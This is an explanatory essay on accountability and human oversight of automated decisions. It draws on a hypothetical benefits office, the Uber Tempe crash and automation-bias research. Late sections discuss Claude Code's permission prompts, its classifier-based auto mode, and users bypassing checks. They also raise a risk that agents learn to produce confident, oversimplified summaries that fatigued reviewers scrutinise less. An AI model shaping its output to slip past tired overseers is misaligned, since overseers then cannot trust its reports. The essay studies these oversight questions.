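Sterz and colleagues, including Baum, would count an approver as an overseer if the approver met all four conditions. Baum and Laux use "oversight" only for the corrective role, although they allow one person to hold both roles. The broader usage seems more natural for an approver who reads the file and refuses to sign because something is wrong, since that person prevents the same harm as a monitor who pulls the letter from the post. Baum and Laux's stricter usage has the advantage that nobody can offer a signature alone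 as proof of oversight, because an approver can sign 400 letters unread and oversee none of them, even though each letter needs the signature.

A monitor can be in the opposite position. Someone might meet all four conditions, watch the system attentively for a month in which it makes no mistakes, and never change a letter, overseeing the system well without deciding anything. If a refused claimant asks why the rules count a lodger's rent as income, the monitor can confirm that the system applied the rule correctly, but someone else must explain why the rule exists.

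## The accountable decision-maker, and blame without control

A claimant who asks why the lodger rule exists wants an explanation from whoever has authority over it. By Bovens's definition, the person with that authority is accountable for the rule only if they must explain it to a forum that can question and judge them, and if they may face consequences.

Some of what organisations call accountability fails this test. An office that consults claimants' groups before writing a rule is taking advice rather than giving an account, which would come after the rule was written. A manager who orders an officer to work faster is controlling the officer without asking for an explanation.

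Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Bovens thinks it does, because an actor who risks nothing is only passing on information. But he avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries can't formally punish anyone but often obtain redress. The consequence may be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

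A benefits office answers to several forums. A tribunal asks whether a refusal was lawful, an auditor asks whether the system was worth its price, and Parliament asks whether the minister's policy is working. Conduct that satisfies one may not satisfy another, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The forums, in turn, face the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider can't tell who did what.

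### Cause, duty and liability

A person can cause harm without being accountable for it. Suppose a technician installs an update as instructed, and it makes the program that reads payslips misread one kind. The office then refuses a claimant it would otherwise have paid, so the technician's work is a cause of the refusal. But the technician had no authority over claims, and a tribunal would learn little by asking the technician to justify the refusal.

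Having a duty is also different from causing harm or having to explain a decision. An officer whose job is to check one payslip in ten may skip the checks on a day when the program makes no mistakes. The officer has neglected a duty but done no harm, and may never have to explain it. On another day, the officer may do every required check, miss the faulty payslip because it was not in the sample, and still have to explain the refusal to a tribunal.

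Legal liability depends on the jurisdiction. A department may have to pay a claimant arrears even if no member of staff did anything wrong, while the minister has to explain the mistake to Parliament without personally owing any money. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, sets out a theory of how organisations commit themselves to decisions that people and AI systems have prepared together, but declines to infer who is liable from who or what did the analysis.

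### What the role requires

An accountable decision-maker needs the authority to reject the system's output. If a tribunal asks why the office refused a claim, an officer who had to accept the system's output can only answer that they had no choice. The tribunal would do better to ask whoever imposed that arrangement.

The officer also needs the relevant information, some of which may lie outside the file. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bibliography entry, which can look complete but refer to a paper that does not exist. A reader can discover this only by searching the literature. Similarly, an officer who sees only the program's summary of a payslip can't tell a correct reading from a plausible misreading. The paper also cites a report by the consultancy Deloitte that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment when the Australian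 government published it. The mistake became known only after a university researcher alerted the media.

Information is little use without time to weigh it, which an officer with 54 seconds a claim does not have.

The officer's reasons must also be their own. If the officer accepted the system's refusal without thinking and worked out a justification later for the tribunal, the justification may be sound, but it does not explain why the officer refused the claim. The officer need not disagree with the system or reach the result independently. A rough test is whether the officer would have decided differently if the reason had been false. An officer who refuses a claim because the claimant's savings are over the limit, and would have granted it if they were under, has their own reason even if the system pointed it out.

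Lastly, an accountable decision-maker needs a forum, meaning someone to whom they must explain their decisions. The other requirements (authority, information and time) also apply to an effective overseer, and Li and colleagues give much the same list for anyone who signs off an AI system's work. The forum distinguishes the accountable decision-maker from an overseer, who can prevent harm for years without having to explain anything to anyone.

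### What a signature leaves out

Hill's "authorisation with answerability" requires more than a signature, which an organisation can collect from someone who meets none of its conditions. The person who authorises a decision must have identifiable authority and reasons that others can inspect, and must answer to a forum entitled to an account of the decision. They must also know what is uncertain about the decision and have a real opportunity to alter, limit or refuse it.

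Hill's main worry is that the uncertainty can be lost before it reaches the person who signs. Suppose the supplier of the benefits system reports that it was right 98 percent of the time on claims from people with one job, and that nobody has tested it on people with several. An analyst uses an AI system to shorten the report and writes "98 percent accurate in tests on simple claims". The manager shortens this to "98 percent accurate" in a briefing, and the director signs. Each cut was fairly ordinary, but the director never learns that the system is untested on people with several jobs, the one fact that would have justified limiting it to people with one.

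Hill calls this loss "qualification attrition". It leaves a "formation–authorisation gap" between the grounds that a sound decision needed and the grounds that the signatory could see and question. A longer document doesn't necessarily close the gap, since a 200-page report can bury the condition about people with one job that a single page could preserve. A more transparent AI model would not help if someone later dropped the condition. Where a signatory can't get an adequate account, Hill suggests that narrowing the decision or making it easier to reverse may be more defensible than adding documents. For example, the director could run the system only on one-job claims for three months.

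Hill presents this as a theory for others to test and reports no measurements, so it is unclear how often such conditions disappear or whether AI makes the loss worse. But the case against relying on signatures does not depend on the answers. The director in the example is competent, has full authority and signed in good faith, but still could not give a tribunal a good reason for using the system on someone with three jobs.

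### Does naming a person keep a decision accountable?

Organisations often answer worries about automation by pointing to a named human. In full, the argument goes something like this:

1. A decision is accountable only if someone must explain it to a forum and may face consequences for it.
2. A computer program cannot be that someone.
3. The organisation must therefore name a person for each decision.
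4. The named person can explain the decision.
5. The named person could have decided otherwise.
6. By judging the named person, a forum therefore judges the decision.

Premise 1 follows from Bovens's definition, and premise 2 is reasonable for present systems. Li and colleagues cite Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a discounted fare after the trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a tribunal rejected the argument. Hill points out that producing an explanation on request is different from holding a position in which one accepts evaluation or provides a remedy.

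The same case counts against premise 3. Air Canada had to answer for a statement that no employee had made, so the "someone" can be an organisation. Bovens notes that courts often hold the organisation responsible because they then don't have to work out which official did what. This works well for getting a passenger's money back, but it does little to establish who should have checked the chatbot.

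Premises 4 and 5 concern what the named person knows and can do, and putting a name on a form doesn't make either premise true. Three hypothetical officers illustrate this. Every decision needs Ruth's signature, which she can refuse to give, but she sees only a score she can't interpret. Una reads and understands every file, but the system sends the letter regardless of what she writes. Paul set the rules and the acceptable error rate but never sees a case.

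| | Ruth | Una | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could have stopped this refusal | Yes | No | No |
| Can explain this refusal | No | Yes | Only the rule behind it |
| Can change the rule | No | No | Yes |

If a tribunal asks Ruth about a refusal, she can say that the score was low and that she saw no reason to object. The tribunal can judge whether she should have signed something she did not understand, but it learns nothing about whether the refusal was right. Her power is also less useful than it seems, because she cannot tell a good decision from a bad one. She can only sign everything, refuse everything or pick at random.

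Una is the best witness in the office, and may even tell the tribunal that the program misread the payslip. Punishing her for the refusal would be unfair. It would also be pointless, because the system will treat the next payslip like it the same way. But she can fairly be held accountable for whether she reported the fault to someone who could fix it.

Paul cannot say why the program misread this payslip, and he could not have stopped the letter. But he can explain why the office refuses people with a given income, why it tolerates eight errors a day, and why it thought one officer was enough. Hill's theory can apply to someone in his position, since a person who approves a system's objectives and thresholds exercises authority in advance over the decisions it makes within them. It would be odd to excuse Paul for eight foreseeable errors a day because he did not know whose claims they would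 be.

The argument therefore works only if premises 4 and 5 are true of the same person and the same decision. The office could meet that condition by giving Una the power to refuse, but a claimant who objects to the rule itself would still need to reach Paul.

Bovens describes several ways for a forum to choose which individual to pursue. It can hold the person at the top answerable for everything, as Parliament does with ministers. This is simple, but that person may have done nothing wrong. The forum can also pick any member of the organisation, which is seldom fair. Or it can judge each official by their own contribution, which is the fairest method but requires the forum to know what each official did. A refused claimant can hardly find that out alone, so the office would have to keep a record of who decided what.

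### When nobody seems responsible

Somebody chose the rules that Ruth, Una and Paul work with, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn create a harder problem. People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could know what it would do and had some control over it. But a program that keeps learning in use may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. It would be unjust to blame either of them, and nobody can sensibly blame the program. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face harms for which nobody is responsible.

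In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that such a gap exists. On his view, moral responsibility is a flexible process that people can adapt to new circumstances, including new technologies. Whether this answers Matthias depends on how people adapt it. If they start blaming operators for things the operators could not foresee, they close the gap in a way that is unfair to the operators.

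A more direct reply is that people need not foresee a harm in detail to be responsible for it. The owner of a large, badly trained dog can't predict which visitor it will bite, but knows it may bite someone. Likewise, a manager who installs a learning system may not know how it will go wrong, but knows that it probably will, and chooses to take the risk. This argument is convincing when the manager was careless, but less so when people tested the system thoroughly and had good reason to use it, and it did harm in a way nobody could have anticipated.

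Perhaps nobody deserves blame in that case, as in some accidents that involve no computer. But a forum can still demand an explanation, and the organisation can still compensate the person harmed. Matthias's argument therefore undermines blame more than it undermines accountability in Bovens's sense.

People can also mistake the problem of many hands for a responsibility gap, where nobody is responsible. When many people contribute to a harm, one or more of them may well be responsible, even if outsiders can't identify them. An organisation that wants to avoid questions has an incentive to claim that nobody was responsible without having investigated.

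### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers would rather design systems to prevent responsibility gaps than argue about who fills them. Their usual term is "meaningful human control", which *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations discussions on autonomous weapons. Governments and campaigners broadly agreed that such control was desirable but disagreed about what it required. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, gave it a philosophical definition.

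They drew on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that is their own. Someone who takes an umbrella because it is raining, and would have left it at home on a dry day, is responding to a reason. A sleepwalker who picks up the same umbrella is not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea to whole systems of people and machines, with two conditions:

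- The tracking condition is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- The tracing condition is that its conduct leads back to at least one person, among those who design or operate it, who understands what it can do and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to be operating the system. A benefits system that refuses everybody with an unexplained bank deposit, and cannot consider a claimant's explanation, fails the tracking condition even if Ruth signs every letter. Ruth can't satisfy the tracing condition, because she does not understand the system. Paul could, if he knows what kinds of mistakes it makes and accepts that he will have to answer for them. An organisation can therefore lose control of a system while designing it, long before an operator fails to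 intervene.

The definition does not specify whose reasons count, and a passenger in a hurry, an engineer who wants a smooth ride and a pedestrian crossing the road want different things from the same car. Liu and Xu report that the concept still has no universally accepted definition, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility for a failure seems unclear, the public sometimes blames the nearest person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how an operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Here, blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

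One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the core melted, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

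Elish finds the same pattern after the crash of Air France Flight 447. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned only further down that Airbus had recognised that the speed probes could ice over. Airbus was already replacing the probes but had not yet replaced the ones on that aircraft.

Not every failure of this kind produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its operators had no sign of the fault except patients' complaints of pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely just after a highly publicised accident. Whether the operator was visibly able to do something also seems to matter. Elish studies public perception,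 mainly in the United States, and a handful of well-known accidents can't show how often operators are unfairly blamed.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), finds fault with the driver's conduct, the car's design and the company's management.

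Vasquez was streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip and spent nearly a third of it looking down. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the collision. It identified her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

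The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software alternately classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time the label changed, it ignored where she had been. It also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so it never predicted her path. When it detected an imminent collision, with 1.2 seconds left, it delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm and to let the driver take over. After that second, hard braking could no longer have prevented the crash, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Simulations by Volvo suggest that its braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

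About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained operators to expect pedestrians crossing in the middle of the road. Uber therefore knew about a hazard that its software could not anticipate, and relied on the operator to deal with it. The NTSB's list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs.

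The NTSB is a limited forum. It can question people and judge what went wrong, but it does not assign blame, its recommendations are not penalties, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

Other forums imposed the consequences, which were uneven. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor ordered Uber's testing in the state suspended. Meyer (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona programme. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, according to WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019).

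Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). The conviction was for an "undesignated felony", which could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal).

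Because of the settlement and the guilty plea, neither case went to a trial that could have examined the design. Uber changed the design anyway, and when testing resumed in December 2018, the Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, the software accounted for people crossing the road anywhere, and each car had two operators again.

### How much blame the driver deserves

Elish, writing before prosecutors charged anyone, thought the case was turning Vasquez into a moral crumple zone. Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief had said that Uber was probably not at fault but that the driver could be charged. The outcome of the criminal cases fits Elish's reading. Uber was cleared and Vasquez pleaded guilty, even though Uber had designed a job that depended on prolonged monitoring, which the NTSB says people are consistently very poor at.

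But Elish's definition concerns people with limited control, and Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and probably enough time to use them. She had been trained, the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge about the system as a factor, and company policy prohibited using a phone. She was not doing her job, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who misread a confusing control room while trying to do theirs. Excusing people whenever their employer was also at fault would excuse almost everyone, and people who neglect a clear duty they can perform deserve some blame for what follows.

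*Arizona State Law Journal* questions whether anyone could reasonably respond in an instant to an emergency like this one. Vasquez's job was to keep watching so that she would not have to. The objection is a good one against jobs that consist of waiting for an alarm.

The NTSB calls the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which may lessen her blame but probably does not remove it. Fading attention during the trip can't explain her distraction, because the video was playing on her phone from the start. If complacency was the cause, she must have developed it on earlier trips, when the car handled the driving by itself. That would match the flight simulator experiments, in which people stopped checking a machine once they had formed a settled opinion of it. An employer can foresee this kind of lapse and should guard against it, but the driver could also have left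 the video off.

Blaming Vasquez does not reduce Uber's responsibility. Either an attentive driver or the Volvo's own brakes alone might have saved Herzberg, so both failures mattered. The idea of a moral crumple zone is most useful for explaining why one of them drew most of the punishment. Ordinary criminal law may be part of the explanation, since a prosecutor can prove what one person was doing at 9:58 p.m. far more easily than who is guilty of a company's poor safety culture. In the letter, the prosecutor did not clear Uber of contributing to the death.

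The two conditions for meaningful human control explain the failure more fully. The car failed the tracking condition because it could not respond properly to a reason as plain as a person in the road. The tracing condition is harder to assess. Vasquez understood that she was there to take over, but someone else at Uber had decided to switch off the Volvo's brakes and remove the second operator. The company also had no experienced safety manager responsible for understanding the combined effect of those decisions.

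### The person on the receiving end

Most of this debate is about operators and their employers. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses a system. Ji thinks it matters more whether the person subject to the decision can understand it, question it and help reshape it.

Clyde (2021) reaches a similar view from the reviewer's side in the opinion article *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*. Clyde describes content moderators at social networks, who see only the posts that a machine passes to them and judge those posts against a fixed checklist. They are responsible for decisions but can't change how the company makes them, and Clyde argues that the executives and engineers who can should be accountable instead. On this account, people want a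 human involved so that they can argue with someone who can justify the decision to them, which even a conscientious reviewer like Ruth can't do.

The power to contest a decision also has limits. Herzberg had no chance to object to Uber's tests before one of its cars hit her. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal, and a claimant who receives too much money has no reason to complain. An office that learns of its errors only from appeals will therefore miss most of them. Bovens doubts whether citizens' panels and interest groups are full forums, because they often can't pass judgement or impose consequences. A claimant usually needs a tribunal or an ombudsman to make the office answer a complaint.

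Even a successful challenge may leave the underlying rule unchanged. Researchers on "recourse" study how a person could get a different result from an algorithm, for instance by changing something within their control. Ji considers this a major advance, but points out that it usually begins after someone else has set the target. The claimant with a lodger might learn that she would qualify if the lodger moved out. That is accurate and she can act on it, but she wanted to know why the rent counts as income. To find out, she needs an answer from Paul and a forum that can make him give one.

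## Whether having to answer for a decision improves it

A tribunal questions Paul about the lodger rule after the refusal. Many people hope that accountability also works in advance, by making someone who expects questions decide more carefully. Psychologists have tested this since the 1980s, at first without machines.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when having to answer to others reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. According to Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, they found that the benefits were usually greatest when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves, and did not know their audience's views. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. For accountability to help,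 people must also respect their audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) gives a theory that would explain these conditions. People who know the audience's views and have not yet taken a position save effort by moving towards those views. If they don't know the audience's views, they think more flexibly and criticise their own reasoning in advance. People who have already committed themselves to a position put their effort into defending it.

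In the benefits office, an officer who knows that the manager wants the queue cleared will therefore tend to approve claims. An officer who first hears from a tribunal months after refusing a claim will look for arguments for the refusal. Under the theory, accountability is more likely to help an officer who knows each morning that a reviewer from another office will ask about a few of that day's decisions. Wilkins objects that real audiences are seldom unknown, since employees know their managers. Even if an office brings in an unfamiliar reviewer, its officers will still know who sets their targets.

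### Answering for the method or the result

A reviewer can hold an officer accountable for the process, by asking what evidence the officer considered and how they weighed it, or for the outcome, by asking only whether the decision turned out to be right. Process accountability seems fairer because a careful officer can still be unlucky, and many researchers have thought that it also produces better judgement.

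*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) tested that belief in three studies of judgements that combine several pieces of evidence. Process accountability led to better judgements in simple tasks, where each piece of evidence counts separately, as when an officer adds up a claimant's wages and savings. The advantage did not extend to more complex tasks, where the meaning of one piece depends on another. A £3,000 deposit might be undeclared income, for example, but not if the claimant has just sold a car.

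If this carries over to the benefits office, having to explain their method would help staff most with the cases that are easiest to automate. But the participants had no machine advising them, and people who do can make other kinds of mistakes.

### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking other evidence. It can lead to errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine did not report it.

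In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, in which they kept a marker on a moving target while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six of the events and gave wrong instructions for six others.

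Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students who did not use it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12.

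The students already thought the aid made more mistakes than it did. They guessed that it was right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, so a warning that the machine makes mistakes may achieve little.

### Does accountability reduce automation bias?

Wilkins looked for experiments on accountability among people working with automation and found only two. In one, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that accountable participants made fewer errors of both omission and commission. In the other, Shah and Bliss's *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but not if the experimenters had made them accountable. This result is encouraging,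 though with four conditions there would have been only about 13 students in each.

Pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, asked pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits to fly scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Those who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful people.

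Perhaps pilots are already so accountable for their flying that an experimenter's instructions add nothing. If so, we can learn little from the gains among students about an official who already signs decisions and expects appeals.

Earlier experimenters had posed as authority figures and stayed in the room, which a tribunal cannot do. Wilkins therefore tested accountability without an authority figure in the room. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the other half thought nobody was collecting data. The groups shared different amounts of resources and had different individual scores, but they did not differ significantly in the combined score of person and program, or in how prepared people felt to justify their actions. The design probably exaggerates the effect of the interview, because people who think nobody is collecting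 data have even less to answer for than in an ordinary experiment.

Wilkins points out that most experiments on accountability are short, so nobody knows how long its effects last. Another gap concerns officials who may have to answer for a machine's errors as well as their own. If people fear blame for following the machine's advice but not for ignoring it, they may reject good advice along with bad. A registered trial, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, is testing how accountability for an AI tool's errors affects people who forecast product demand, and is due to end in December 2027.

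Motivation may explain part of the benefit attributed to accountability. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) varied how much money participants had at stake when they used AI advice to detect fake reviews. With more to lose, people used the advice more appropriately and were better at discounting it when it was wrong, whether or not the AI explained its advice. An officer who decides claims has a weaker financial incentive, because the money belongs to someone else.

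Expertise matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. These workers made judgements in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies that found no bias all used specialists doing their own kind of work.

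Experiments with online workers and risk scores may therefore exaggerate how readily a judge would defer to a score. But specialists know more than online workers and also have more reason to care, so comparing the two groups can't show whether a judge who defers less does so because of knowledge or a sense of duty.

### When two deciders do worse than one

Even an unbiased and conscientious person may make a good machine's decisions worse. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Wilson and colleagues report that these losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining the two also tended to produce losses when the AI was better than the people, and gains when it was not.

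The benefits office shows how this could happen. Each time the officer overrules the system, the officer either corrects an error or creates one, so overruling reduces errors only if the officer is right more than half the time:

change in errors = mistaken overrulings − correct overrulings

The officer described earlier objects to 40 percent of wrong decisions and 5 percent of right ones. If every objection reversed a decision, the officer would raise the day's errors from 8 to about 24. If the system were much worse and got 160 claims wrong, the same officer would correct 64 of them and reverse 12 right decisions, reducing the errors to 108.

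The officer is equally perceptive in both cases, so the pattern can occur without anyone becoming lazy when the machine improves. A combination that is worse than the better of the two can still be better than the officer alone. If the officer alone would get 40 claims wrong, claimants are better off with the combination's 24 errors, though the system alone would make even fewer.

Accuracy is only part of an official's job, and a government might accept some loss of accuracy to keep a person who can give claimants reasons. But it should not promise that human review will reduce errors unless it has tested this.

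### Agents that ask for permission

Users of coding agents can face dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long required users to approve each action by default. Mitchell and colleagues describe the result as "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't establish fatigue, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 percent if that share of the agent's requests were reasonable.

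Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is stronger evidence. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study and did not know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. At some point, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

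Anthropic ran the same commands through "auto mode", in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) replaces the user's approval. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total blocked to 943.

One reason to discount these results somewhat is that Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits when agents run without interruption. Another is that the testers had no code of their own to lose, and people in *Raising the Stakes* did better when they had more at stake. The comparison also leaves out how often the testers and the classifier stopped harmless commands. Still, users with real code at risk would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match the classifier.

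Evidence from real use points in the same direction but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and people may use manual approval for different kinds of work than auto mode.

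### From approving to interrupting

Many users had stopped approving each action before Anthropic changed the default in August 2026. By June, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Almost all of them had a rule that allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses all permission checks.

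Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that what looks like neglect may have a different explanation. Blockchain News reports its main figures. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

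Experienced users may have moved from approving the agent's actions to monitoring them, letting the agent work and stopping it when it goes wrong. If they had simply stopped caring, they would probably have interrupted less. Monitoring could be a sensible use of attention, because someone watching the work as a whole might notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, which someone approving 60 small edits one by one could miss.

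The rise in interruptions doesn't prove that users monitor well. Users who approve each action have less need to interrupt, because the agent stops to ask and they can refuse then. Without those stops, interruptions should become more common even if users pay no more attention. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* also acknowledges that some users may just be adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences. And people who reach 750 sessions are likely to be those for whom the agent worked well from the start.

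The work itself may have changed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that the longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists more ambitious tasks and product improvements as possible reasons, along with growing trust.

The agent no longer waits for approval, so it keeps acting when the user looks away. A user who starts it with permission checks off and then leaves is supposed to be monitoring it but isn't. Anthropic's experiment included planted dangerous actions only in prompts that asked for approval, so it did not measure how well users monitor an agent. That would require planting dangerous actions in sessions where people watch and interrupt.

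In auto mode, the classifier decides on routine actions. When it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions manually. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem goes beyond inattention at a prompt. In their view, overseeing AI gradually damages the overseer, and the current design of agents contributes to this. Their position paper includes no experiment, and they infer the lasting decline from other researchers' studies.

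Anthropic's testers performed worse as a session went on, but this doesn't establish a lasting loss. The decline could be due to fatigue or habit, and the testers may have recovered by the next morning. If the loss were lasting, they would perform worse at the start of later sessions, after rest.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback and often judge agents by how users respond. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which users then scrutinise even less. They present this as a risk, without measurements, and propose checking for it by tracking whether an agent's style changes as its users show signs of fatigue.

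One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often while a longer plan is already under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. The usage data fit either view, since experienced users interrupt more but also hand over more to the agent.

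### Changing how people approve

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies but do not say how large an effect each has. The first is for people to record their own view before they see the machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), in its summary of earlier research, reports that deciding first reduces over-reliance on AI.

The main drawback is time, because the person has to do the whole task. The benefits officer could do that for only 36 of the day's 400 claims, and would still be wrong in most disagreements with a more accurate system. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

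Recording a view first may backfire when the person has to answer for it. Mitchell and colleagues count the record as an advantage because it leaves an audit trail. But the 1989 theory predicts that people defend positions they feel committed to, and an officer has a reason to stick to "refuse" after entering it where a reviewer will see it. The office could tell officers that it expects them to revise some first views, and it could question them only about the final decision.

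Forced pauses also take time. Ten seconds on each of 400 claims is 67 minutes, nearly a fifth of the officer's six-hour day, and the officer may not spend that time thinking. Where the interface requires effort may matter more than how much it requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An office therefore encourages approval if officers can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse.

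People can also turn off checks that slow them down. According to Anthropic, fatigue with permission prompts was pushing engineers at Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, to bypass the checks entirely. A pause that makes each decision slightly better could still do harm if enough users bypass it.

Explanations are a popular alternative, but *Trusting the Tool* notes that they can increase over-reliance. They reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem unaided. An explanation that points to the payslip line where the system found a figure would meet this condition, because the officer can check it there. A paragraph about why a claimant is unlikely to find work probably would not.

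Organisations could also measure how closely people review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job. Planted errors would be harder to game than review times, since an officer can easily leave a file open for three minutes without reading it.

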